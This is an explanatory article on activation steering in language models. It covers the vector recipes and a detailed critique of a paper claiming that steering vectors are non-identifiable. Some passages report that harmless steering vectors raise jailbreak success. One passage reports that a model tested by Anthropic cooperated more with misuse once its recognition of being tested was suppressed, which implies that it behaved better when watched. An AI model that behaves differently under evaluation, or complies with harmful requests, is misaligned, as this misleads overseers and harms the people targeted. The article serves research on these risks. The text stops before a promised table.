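# Steering vectors in language models: whether they are unique, and whether harmless steering makes jailbreaks easier

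## What is activation steering, and what is in doubt about it?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. A developer adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through a chosen point in the network. The model's weights (the parameters set during training) and the user's prompt stay the same. Depending on the vector, the model might flatter the user more, answer in Portuguese, or refuse less often.

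Developers use steering to control models because it takes less compute than retraining. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also treat it as evidence of how models represent concepts. Recent work has cast doubt on whether a vector that makes a model more honest must be how the model represents honesty. It has also cast doubt on the assumption that a vector made for a harmless purpose has harmless effects.

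### Layers, the residual stream and logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a model used repeatedly in steering experiments, has 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in a way that makes steering easy to follow. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes an update and adds that update back. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The model is more likely to produce a token next if that token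 has a higher logit.

Because layers pass information by adding to a shared sum, a researcher can add a vector to it too, and that vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. People who look for a concept inside a model therefore tend to look for a direction, which may involve all the coordinates. There are many directions to choose from, since the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

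### The steering operation

Write h for the residual stream at some layer and token, v for the steering vector, and α for the steering strength. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

and the later layers process h′ just as they would have processed h. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to get v. Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, running a new optimisation for each one. Turner and colleagues instead ran the model once on the word "Love" and once on "Hate", then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the resulting vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small model, made it write about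 weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without steering.

Papers that use the same formula differ in where they apply it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found the largest effects near layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, also steer the prompt's tokens. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes steering at one position, just before the answer.

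Papers also differ in how strongly they steer. Korznikov and colleagues scale v to length 1, then set α to between 0.25 and 2 times the average length of the activations at that layer. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviours and use multipliers such as 1 and −1. An α of 1 can therefore be a small push in one paper and a large one in another. Panickssery and colleagues also found that larger multipliers made the model's writing worse, which limits how strong steering can be in practice.

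### Where the vector comes from

The most common recipe is the difference in means, which takes the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on prompts that show its opposite. Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, and someone recorded them for two pairs of prompts, each pair with a polite and a rude version:

- Pair 1: polite (2, 1, 0), rude (0, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 0, −1).
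- Pair 2: polite (3, 0, 2), rude (1, −2, 1). The difference is (2, 2, 1).

The steering vector is the average of the two differences, (2, 1, 0). A token with activation (1, 1, 1) moves to (2, 1.5, 1) at α = 0.5, and to (0, 0.5, 1) at α = −0.5. The vector's third coordinate is 0 because the differences in that coordinate had opposite signs in the two pairs and cancelled out. Panickssery and colleagues use hundreds of pairs, where Turner and colleagues used one, so that differences like these average out.

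But averaging removes only what varies at random. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts stays in the vector, including unintended ones. Panickssery and colleagues build each pair from one multiple-choice question, ending one prompt with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other prompt with the other letter. They report that the activations always separate by letter, whatever the question is about, while separation by behaviour appears roughly a third of the way through the layers. The letter's effect cancels only if the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as it is B.

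Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) apply PCA to the differences between paired activations and use the first principal component as their vector. They often work without labels, so a difference may point towards the concept or away from it. When they know the direction of each difference, they flip every other one.

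The polite and rude prompts show why the flip matters. Flip the first difference and the two points become (−2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1), which lie apart along (2, 1, 0), the same direction as the difference in means. Leave it unflipped and the points lie apart along (0, 1, 1), which captures how the two pairs disagree and misses most of what they share. (The exact match depends on there being only two pairs, and on skipping a step in which Zou and colleagues rescale each difference to the same length.)

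The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because a vector and its negative lie along the same line. PCA could just as easily return (−2, −1, 0), and adding that vector would make the model ruder. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign. They also warn that with few examples, the first component sometimes captures a superficial feature that the examples happen to share.

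The third source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active units. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) says how active unit i is, and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to that unit. For any given token nearly all the fᵢ are zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

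Each direction dᵢ is an SAE feature, and a developer can use it directly as v. In Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model's replies centre on the bridge. With difference in means, the researcher starts from a concept and computes a vector for it. An SAE produces the vectors first, and people then infer what each one represents from the text that activates it, so the label on a feature is a hypothesis.

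### Why developers steer, and what refusal has to do with it

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. People or other models rate sample answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A model trained this way should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but it may also refuse harmless requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmless instructions to Gemma-7B-it, a small open model from Google, and it refused 18% of them. When steered with a vector that makes compliance more likely, it refused 1%.

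Developers also steer models to reduce needless refusals and to control format, persona or tone of voice. Many applications, for example, need output in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. In the same study, a JSON vector raised the share of valid output from Gemma-7B-it from 69% to 81%. Steering vectors also take little compute to make. Panickssery and colleagues computed one in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

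A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks, and programs generate others by repeatedly rewriting a request based on the model's replies. Researchers usually measure how well jailbreaks work by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 400 harmful requests, the ASR is 15%. Researchers also report the ASR for harmful requests sent without a jailbreak.

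Another model normally judges the answers, and the rules for judging differ between papers. Xiong and colleagues' judge checks whether an answer is both harmful and relevant to the original request. Korznikov and colleagues, who call their measure the compliance rate, count incoherent answers as safe. People who checked their judge found that 94% of the answers it had marked harmful were harmful. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore come from the judges.

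### Two doubts and three claims

One doubt is whether a vector that works is the direction the model itself uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering cannot establish this, because many different vectors would produce the same behaviour. In the three-number model, if the later layers ignored the third coordinate, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would steer the model identically, and its output could not show which of them was its own politeness direction.

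This matters in practice because Anthropic steers models in its safety testing before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so when testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with that recognition. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to the result Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may be somewhat less safe in real use than the tests indicate, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case the steering removed a safeguard that would have worked in real use too. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the suppressed directions represent, which the change in behaviour alone does not show.

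The other doubt is whether a vector tested on one behaviour also changes others, especially refusal. The early papers checked for side effects mostly by testing knowledge. Turner and colleagues checked whether steered models could still complete factual sentences. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with each question cut to two options. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They describe the effect as not significant, but guessing would score 0.5, so the worst case lost nearly half of the model's margin over chance. A model can also keep all its knowledge and still become more likely to help with fraud. Korznikov and colleagues show a case in which steering with an SAE feature for Portuguese made Llama 3.1 8B answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a harmful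 request that it had refused without steering. Xiong and colleagues report higher attack success rates from their compliance and JSON vectors, both made from harmless data.

It helps to keep apart three claims that people often make together about a steering vector:

- It is effective: adding it changes the tested behaviour in the intended way.
- It is unique: no vector in a different direction would do the same.
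- It is meaningful: the model's own computation uses this direction for the concept when nobody is steering.

A steering experiment directly tests whether a vector is effective, but not whether it is unique or meaningful. In the three-number model, (2, 1, 0) is effective but not unique. A unique vector could still fail to be meaningful, for instance if it worked by making the letter A more likely in a test where A was usually the wanted answer. A direction can also carry information about a concept without being much use for steering. Zou and colleagues warn that what works for reading a concept from a model's activations may not work for controlling it. Templeton and colleagues therefore test both whether the concept is present in the text when a feature is active and whether changing the feature changes what the model writes.

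Even a vector that passed on all three counts could have side effects. Suppose a vector were the only direction a model uses for JSON. Adding it might still cause later layers to make an opening brace more likely and a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" less likely, whatever the user had asked for.

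## Does a model's behaviour fix a unique steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a researcher who sees how a steering vector changes a model's output, for example by making it more polite, cannot work out from that change which vector was used. Their paper, which appeared in February 2026 and has been revised several times since, relies on a short linear algebra proof that works for one prompt and small steering strengths. It is much less clear whether the result extends to all prompts and to the strengths that people use.

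### What would make a vector unique

The paper considers two levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sees only the prompts and the model's text. With white-box access to a single layer, she can also read and change that layer's activations. Most steering research relies on white-box access because computing a difference in means requires activations. The proof also assumes white-box access.

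Let h(x) be the activation at the last token of a prompt x, and let F stand for the later layers, which turn that activation into logits. Two steering vectors v and v′ are observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′)

for every prompt x and every steering strength α. A vector is identifiable if no vector in a different direction is observationally equivalent to it.

The words "in a different direction" exclude multiples of v. Adding 2v at α = 1 is the same as adding v at α = 2, so no experiment on outputs could distinguish v from its multiples. This ambiguity is harmless, and Venkatesh and Kurapath treat v and cv as the same direction for any nonzero c.

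The definition compares only outputs. A researcher with white-box access also has activations, and taking the difference in their means over a fixed set of prompts always gives the same vector. But another method may give a different vector, and the question is whether the model's behaviour could show which one is right.

### The proof for a single prompt

The later layers are far from linear, but over a small enough step almost any smooth function is close to a straight line. Near a given activation,

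o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the vector of logits without steering, o is the vector of logits with steering, and J is the Jacobian. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream. Each entry gives the rate at which one token's logit changes as one coordinate changes.

Now suppose there is a direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Such directions make up the null space of J. Then

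J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ change the logits by the same amount. The same goes for v + 2v₀, v − 7v₀ and every other vector of this form. If v has any effect at all, then Jv is not zero, v lies outside the null space, and none of these vectors is a multiple of v. A single null direction is therefore enough to produce infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

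Take a model with three numbers per token and two logits, and let

J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]].

The third column is zero, so the third coordinate has no effect. With v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5), both Jv and Jv′ equal (1, 0). The two vectors are about 79 degrees apart but steer the model identically. Equivalent vectors can point in nearly opposite directions. For example, (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) are about 157 degrees apart, and both give (1, 0).

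If the residual stream has d dimensions and J has rank r (the number of independent directions that affect the logits), the null space has d − r dimensions. An earlier version of the paper illustrates this with hypothetical rather than measured values, d = 4,096 and r ≈ 3,100, which give a null space of about 996 dimensions.

The argument works only if r is smaller than d, and the paper's stated assumptions don't guarantee that. The assumptions are that the later layers have derivatives almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that J has rank at least 1, so that steering can have some effect. These allow J to have full rank, and so does its shape. Venkatesh and Kurapath give typical sizes of about 50,000 for the vocabulary and 4,000 for the residual stream, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns can easily have full rank, in which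 case its null space contains only zero. They acknowledge that the maximum rank is d, but argue that the effective rank is lower in large models.

### Each prompt has its own Jacobian

Observational equivalence requires equal outputs on every prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the three-number model has logits h₁ and h₂ + h₃². On a prompt with activation (0, 0, 0), the slope of h₃² is zero and the Jacobian is the J above, so v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5) are equivalent to first order. On a prompt with activation (0, 0, 1), the slope is 2 and the Jacobian becomes [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 2]]. Then Jv = (1, 0) but Jv′ = (1, 10), because the 5 in the third coordinate now affects the second logit to first order.

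For v and v + v₀ to match on all prompts, v₀ must lie in the null space of every J(x) at once. The detailed proof in the paper picks v₀ from the null space of J, with no prompt specified, and then asserts equality for all prompts. An example that is not in the paper shows why this step can fail. Take three prompts and a single logit, with Jacobians

J₁ = [1 0 0], J₂ = [0 1 0], J₃ = [0 0 1].

The null space of J₁ is the plane of vectors whose first coordinate is zero, and the null spaces of the other two Jacobians are also planes. The only vector in all three planes is (0, 0, 0), so the three prompts together determine v completely, even though each prompt alone determines only one of its three coordinates.

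Venkatesh and Kurapath raise this issue in an earlier version of the paper and argue that more data would not help. They stack the Jacobians of many prompts into one matrix and correctly note that its null space is the intersection of the separate null spaces. The ambiguity therefore persists, they say, if the prompts share a null space, and they give an example in which all the prompts measure the same 3,200 of 4,096 dimensions. Whether real prompts share a null space in this way still needs to be checked.

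They also appeal to the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on how precisely data can determine a quantity. For a fixed J, the information that the outputs contain about v is proportional to JᵀJ, which is zero along null directions, so the uncertainty there is infinite however many samples are collected. This is right for repeated samples with the same Jacobian, but information from different prompts adds up. In the example with three prompts, J₁ᵀJ₁ + J₂ᵀJ₂ + J₃ᵀJ₃ is the identity matrix, so the uncertainty is finite in every direction.

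Whether the steering vector is unique therefore depends largely on how much the null spaces overlap. Two randomly chosen 996-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space almost surely meet only at zero. Even if each Jacobian had a rank of just 100, 41 prompts with unrelated Jacobians would be enough to remove the ambiguity. But if every prompt had the same null space, adding more prompts would not reduce the ambiguity.

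Real models seem to fall in between. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse an interpretability tool from Anthropic that averages Jacobians over prompts and token positions. These Jacobians measure effects on the residual stream at the last layer, one step before the logits. In four open models, they found that the average Jacobian amplifies directions in a different pattern from the Jacobians of individual prompts. They also show mathematically that the average favours directions whose effects agree across contexts. They suggest that effects might disagree when a prompt contains the rule "today is opposite day", which forces the model to process what follows differently. Their result concerns directions with strong, consistent effects. It doesn't establish how many directions have no effect on any prompt, and Proposition 1 would apply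 to all prompts only if such directions exist.

The same tool defines a "J-space", but what lies outside it is not necessarily the missing null space, because the J-space is based on an average Jacobian. For each vocabulary token, the tool computes a direction in the residual stream from the average Jacobian and the weights that produce that token's logit. It then describes an activation as a combination of a few of these directions. A direction that has no effect on any prompt has an average effect of zero, but so does one that raises some logit by 1 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half.

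The requirement is even stricter for longer answers. J describes an activation's effect on the next token's logits, but later tokens also depend on earlier activations. Ostrow and colleagues therefore compute separate Jacobians for the effect one token later, two tokens later and so on. For two steering vectors to produce the same whole answer, their difference must have no effect at any of these distances.

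### A weak effect is not a zero effect

A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The exact rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and only exact zeros put a direction in the null space. Effective rank is a looser idea, roughly the number of singular values that are large, and papers calculate it differently. Take a matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 0.01:

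- Its exact rank is 3.
- Venkatesh and Kurapath, in an earlier version, count the singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest. With a threshold of one hundredth, that gives 2. With one ten-thousandth, the threshold they suggest, it gives 3.
- Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, square the singular values, convert them to shares of the total and take the exponential of the entropy (a measure of how evenly the shares are spread). That gives about 1.65.
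- *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square. That gives 1.25.

Three of these numbers can be below 3 even though this matrix has no null space and a push along its weakest direction still changes the output.

Fernando and Guitchounts made the best measurements of real Jacobians, computing them exactly for 1,000 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each Jacobian describes how a change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the next. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is around 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and 100,000 to a million in most of the others. A null direction would make this ratio infinite. The middle layers therefore have full rank, and the others seem to, although rounding errors can make a tiny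 singular value hard to tell from zero when the ratio is a million. If every layer has full rank, so does any sequence of layers, and no vector that a developer adds at layer 16 disappears completely before the end of the stack.

Llama rescales the final residual vector to a standard size before computing logits, so making that vector longer or shorter has almost no effect on them. (A tiny constant in the formula keeps the effect from being exactly zero.) For practical purposes, J therefore has a null space of at least one dimension, and Proposition 1 holds for a single prompt. But the change at layer 16 that lengthens the final vector depends on that vector's direction, which differs between prompts.

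The effective rank is far lower. Fernando and Guitchounts report an effective rank of about 436 out of 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone, and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Across all layers, the effective rank is about 42 for OLMo and 5.9 for Gemma, which has 42 layers. Before training, OLMo's effective rank across all layers is already only about 326, and training reduces it nearly eightfold. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a similar decline with depth for an approximate Jacobian, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network. In Llama, the steepest drop occurs in the early layers, which a vector added in the middle of the network does not pass through.

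These numbers make approximate non-uniqueness plausible, because many directions matter far less than a few dominant ones. Fernando and Guitchounts go further and write that only about seven directions survive passing through Llama. That claim is too strong for the question of uniqueness, because effective rank measures each direction relative to the strongest. A matrix with singular values 1,000 and 1 has an effective rank very close to 1, yet a change along the second direction keeps its full size when the matrix is applied.

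Venkatesh and Kurapath's own estimate is further removed from J. The fourth version of their paper reports effective ranks of 57 and 139, based on the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. Covariance measures how activations vary from prompt to prompt, not how later layers respond to a push, and a model could respond strongly to a push in a direction along which its activations hardly vary. They acknowledge in the limitations section that the link between the two is unverified. Also, if each prompt contributes one activation, as the paper's notation suggests, the covariance matrix can't have rank above 200, so the estimate would be low for any model.

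Approximate equivalence also weakens as steering gets stronger. If v₀ has length 5 and points along a direction with singular value 0.01, adding αv₀ shifts the logits by 0.05α, which is negligible at α = 1 and large at α = 100. Curvature adds a second error, even where Jv₀ is exactly zero. In the model whose second logit is h₂ + h₃², starting from (0, 0, 0), steering with (1, 0, 0) at strength α gives logits (α, 0), while (1, 0, 5) gives (α, 25α²). The discrepancy is a quarter of the intended effect at α = 0.01 and 25 times the intended effect at α = 1.

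Venkatesh and Kurapath say that this curvature error is negligible for small α, and leave the full nonlinear case to future work. Experiments would have to show how small α needs to be, and some of the strengths in use are large. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, add vectors up to twice as long as the average activation.

### Rewriting the model in other coordinates

Earlier versions of the paper had a second argument, which doesn't depend on a linear approximation. Pick any invertible matrix A. Replace every activation h with Ah, and replace the weights W that read it with WA⁻¹. The next layer then receives

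WA⁻¹(Ah + αAv) = W(h + αv)

which is what it received before. The rewritten model behaves identically, but its steering vector is Av where the original's was v. Since there are infinitely many choices of A, there are infinitely many such vectors. The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues describe is a special case.

The argument is correct, but it compares two different models. Let W = [3 0 0], h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), so that W(h + v) = 9. If A doubles the first coordinate, the rewritten model has weights [1.5 0 0], activation (4, 1, 0) and steering vector (2, 0, 0), and the result is still 9. The two steering vectors represent the same change in different coordinates, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature. But steering doesn't change the original model's weights, so adding (2, 0, 0) to its activation gives 12. The symmetry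 is therefore no reason to think that a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed) has several equivalent steering vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath noticed this. In an earlier version, they acknowledge that only the null-space argument applies to deployed models, but they still use the symmetry as half of the proof and conclude that uniqueness fails even in principle. By the fourth version, they have moved the symmetry to an appendix, and they prove Proposition 1 with the null-space argument alone and only "within the local linear approximation". The abstract still describes steering vectors as "fundamentally non-identifiable", without that restriction.

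### What the proof establishes

For a given prompt, if J has a null direction, then infinitely many steering vectors have the same first-order effect on the logits. This is proved, but the paper's definition requires equal outputs on every prompt and at every strength. To meet it, someone would have to find a direction that never affects the output of the later layers.

Some models do have a null space that all prompts share. GPT-2-XL, the model that Turner and colleagues steered towards weddings, subtracts the average of a token's coordinates from each coordinate before any layer uses them, and again before computing logits. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on any prompt, at any strength, so v and v + (5, 5, …, 5) are exactly observationally equivalent in that model. This null direction is only one dimension out of 1,600, and a researcher can remove it by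 requiring the coordinates of v to average zero. Llama and Qwen, the model families in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, skip the subtraction, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Venkatesh and Kurapath neither prove nor measure a null space that all prompts share in those models.

A weaker kind of non-uniqueness is much easier to show. Steering studies usually compare average scores on one trait, such as politeness, rather than every logit on every prompt. Suppose the single logit in the example with J₁, J₂ and J₃ is a politeness score. The vector (1, 0, 0) raises it by 1 on the first prompt only, and (0, 1, 0) raises it by 1 on the second prompt only. Both raise the average by a third, so they are trait-equivalent, meaning that they score alike on the tested trait even though their outputs may differ in other ways. To first order, an average score depends on v only through one weighted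 sum of its coordinates, so in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions there are 4,095 independent ways to change v without changing the average. An experiment that compares average scores can therefore find many interchangeable vectors even in a model whose logits would determine v exactly.

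## What do experiments with interchangeable vectors show?

The proof does not show whether the steering vectors people use have equivalents in real models. Venkatesh and Kurapath ran several experiments to test this and concluded that many different vectors steer equally well. But most of their results would look much the same if the steering had hardly worked. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, because they measure every effect against the unsteered model.

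### Adding a random direction

In the fourth version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath test five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and in Alibaba's smaller open model, Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they compute a steering vector v as a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. One formality pair, from another version of the paper, asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. They then pick a random direction u perpendicular to v and compare steering with v to steering with v + u on 100 new prompts.

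The experiments use Cohen's d to measure the gap between outputs steered with v and outputs steered with v + u. Cohen's d is the difference between the two sets' average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, which is roughly how much scores vary within each set. If the average politeness score is 0.80 with v and 0.77 with v + u, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.15, then d is 0.2. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

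Averaged over traits, d was 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other. Values this small are close to what chance would produce. If each of the 100 prompts contributes one score, two independent sets of scores from the very same vector would differ by a d of about 0.11 on average, ignoring the sign. So the experiment found no clear difference between v and v + u on the tested traits. (Showing that two things are equivalent takes more than failing to find a difference, and statisticians have separate tests for it.)

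Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried 50 random directions, so it is unlikely that they picked only a few unusually harmless ones. But the meaning of the result depends on the length of u relative to v and on how much v itself changed the outputs.

### How far did the vector move?

In the tests that score traits, u has length 1. The paper doesn't give the length of v, so readers can't calculate how different the two vectors were. Adding u turns v by 45 degrees if v also has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if v has length 10. In that second case, the experiment compares two nearly identical vectors.

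Another version of the paper, which tests three traits, describes a different rule. There, Venkatesh and Kurapath choose the size of u so that v + u is about as long as v. But u is perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras's theorem

|v + u|² = |v|² + |u|²

and the two lengths can be close only if u is short. To keep v + u within 5% of the length of v, for example, u must be less than a third as long as v. The rule therefore limits how different the two vectors can be.

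A longer u would have made the test more demanding, though perhaps not by much. To first order, a vector changes an average trait score only through its component along a single direction g. A random direction in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to g, with a typical cosine (a measure of alignment, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones) of about 1/64 in size. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with g, a random u as long as v would typically change the score by about 5% as much as v does.

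This would happen even if the model had a single politeness direction and used it for nothing else, because v + u still contains all of v. Adding random directions therefore shows that a steering vector can include a large irrelevant component without losing its effect, but it doesn't show whether the model has one politeness direction or many.

The test also doesn't check the null-space argument directly, because a random direction is not a null direction. In an earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 20–25% of a random perturbation (measured by squared length) falls in the null space. The rest reaches the output, but they expect its effects to be scattered across the vocabulary rather than to push towards any one trait. That's a reasonable explanation of why trait scores might not change, but it implies that the logits do change.

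### Did the original vector do anything?

A small d between v and v + u is interesting only if v itself has a large effect. Consider two imaginary experiments, both with a standard deviation of 0.15:

| | No steering | Steering with v | Steering with v + u | d between v and v + u | Share of v's effect that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steering | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 95% |
| Weak steering | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0% |

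Both rows have the same value of d. In the first row, v + u is a good substitute for v. In the second, v + u has no effect and v has almost none.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compare v with no steering only in a plot, without giving the numbers. Several other results suggest that v had little effect, at least in the version with three traits. When they steer with u alone in that version, the outputs score 95.6% to 101.5% as high as outputs steered with v. It's much more likely that the scores barely respond to steering than that almost any random vector makes a model as formal, polite or funny as the vector made for that purpose. In the second row of the table, a vector with no effect would score 0.78 against 0.80 for v, or 97.5%.

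The scoring method may be part of the problem. In the three-trait version, a program looks for words that mark a text as formal or informal, polite or rude, humorous or serious, and combines them with sentence length and other features of style into a score from 0 to 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that some scores reach the top of this range. They also report that formality scores for v and v + u differ by less than 0.022 in Qwen, which they describe as a deviation of less than 2.5%. Both figures can be right only if the scores are around 0.9, and no vector can make a model that already scores 0.9 much more formal on this scale.

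Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that scores under the two vectors would correlate strongly from prompt to prompt, as one would expect if v and v + u had the same effect on each output. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. They attribute the weak correlations to ceiling effects and suggest relying on d instead. Ceiling effects and the randomness of sampled text both weaken correlations. But a ceiling also hides differences between averages, so it's a reason to trust d less as well.

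The fourth version repeats the comparison at steering strengths up to α = 3. Because α multiplies the whole of v + u, the angle between v and v + u is the same at every strength. If v + u is a near copy of v at α = 1, it is still a near copy at α = 3, so curves that stay together over a range of strengths are less persuasive than they look. The plot is useful for showing how far both curves rise as α grows. They must agree at α = 0, where neither vector has any effect, and if they stay flat from there, their closeness doesn't show whether one vector can replace the other.

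### Two recipes, nearly opposite vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compute a vector for each trait with PCA and compare it with the difference in means. This is a better comparison because neither vector is built from the other. The cosines between the two range from −0.54 to 0.32, which correspond to angles of about 123 to 71 degrees. Every d is below 0.27.

Similar scores would be good evidence for trait-equivalence if both vectors in each pair steered strongly. A negative cosine doesn't rule out equivalence, since equivalent vectors can point in nearly opposite directions. But PCA leaves the sign of its vector arbitrary, so in a pair with a cosine of −0.54, the PCA vector may have the wrong sign. It should then make the model less polite where the difference-in-means vector makes it more polite. If their scores are similar anyway, a simpler explanation may be that neither vector affects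 the scores much.

Steering with −v would be an easy way to check whether the score responds to steering. If v makes a model more formal and −v makes it less formal, a small d between two other vectors is informative. If v and −v also score alike, the small values of d in the other tests show only that the measurement is insensitive.

### Other kinds of prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath also test whether the equivalence holds when the prompts change. They use medical, legal and creative topics, then emails, tweets and academic writing, and finally prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. They conclude that non-uniqueness is a "robust geometric property" that persists across diverse prompts.

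In the fourth version, d is near 0.7 for two traits even on the ordinary prompts, before any shift. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random output steered with the higher-scoring vector would then score above a random output steered with the other about 69% of the time. On this evidence, v and v + u are not even trait-equivalent for those two traits.

The version with three traits has a similar problem. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and kind of prompt, d ranges from 0.21 to 0.63, always above the 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath use as their limit for a negligible effect. They say 88% of the values are below 0.5, but in their table only 17 of 24 (71%) are. On ordinary prompts, formality in Qwen has a d of 0.44 here and 0.075 in the main experiment, although both are meant to compare v with v + u.

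Small samples could explain the discrepancy. If the experiment used only about ten prompts of each kind, chance alone would give an average d between 0.3 and 0.4, and the vectors may be equivalent even though the experiment was too noisy to show it. If it used many more prompts, the differences would be real. Either way, the results don't support the claim that the equivalence is robust. No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments.

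### The logits do change

Trait scores reduce a whole answer to one number. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compare the next-token logits directly, with the random direction u scaled to the same length as v. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moves the logits a distance of 43.73 from their unsteered values. Adding u moves them another 40.93, which is 94% as far. A null direction would have moved them by roughly zero.

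Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless count the result as evidence of equivalence, because they compare it with a different baseline. They calculate

R = (distance between the logits for v and for v + u) / (distance between the logits for v and for w)

where w is a norm-matched random vector, meaning a random direction scaled to the length of v. An R below 1 means that adding u to v changes the logits less than replacing v with w. They find R below 1 in every case and conclude that perpendicular perturbations preserve the output better than random directions do.

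But R should be below 1 even if there is nothing special about u. Imagine a model in which every direction matters equally, so that a push of length 1 always moves the logits by a distance s. Let v, u and w all have length L. Going from v to v + u is a step of length L, which moves the logits by sL. Going from v to w means removing v and adding w. Those two changes are nearly perpendicular, so the step has length √(L² + L²) = √2 L, and it moves the logits by √2 sL. Then

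R = sL / (√2 sL) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

This benchmark is calculated from the definition of R and does not appear in the paper. A model in which every direction matters equally has no null space, yet it would still pass the test. In the fourth version, Qwen's R values are between 0.67 and 0.73, almost exactly what such a model would give.

The version with three traits has more varied results. By the same reasoning, each R gives an estimate of how far u moves the logits compared with v. If v moves them by a and a random vector of the same length moves them by b, then R ≈ b/√(a² + b²), so b/a ≈ R/√(1 − R²). This holds to first order if the different vectors move the logits in roughly perpendicular directions. In the table below, R and the share of unchanged top tokens come from Venkatesh and Kurapath, and the third column gives the resulting estimate of b/a.

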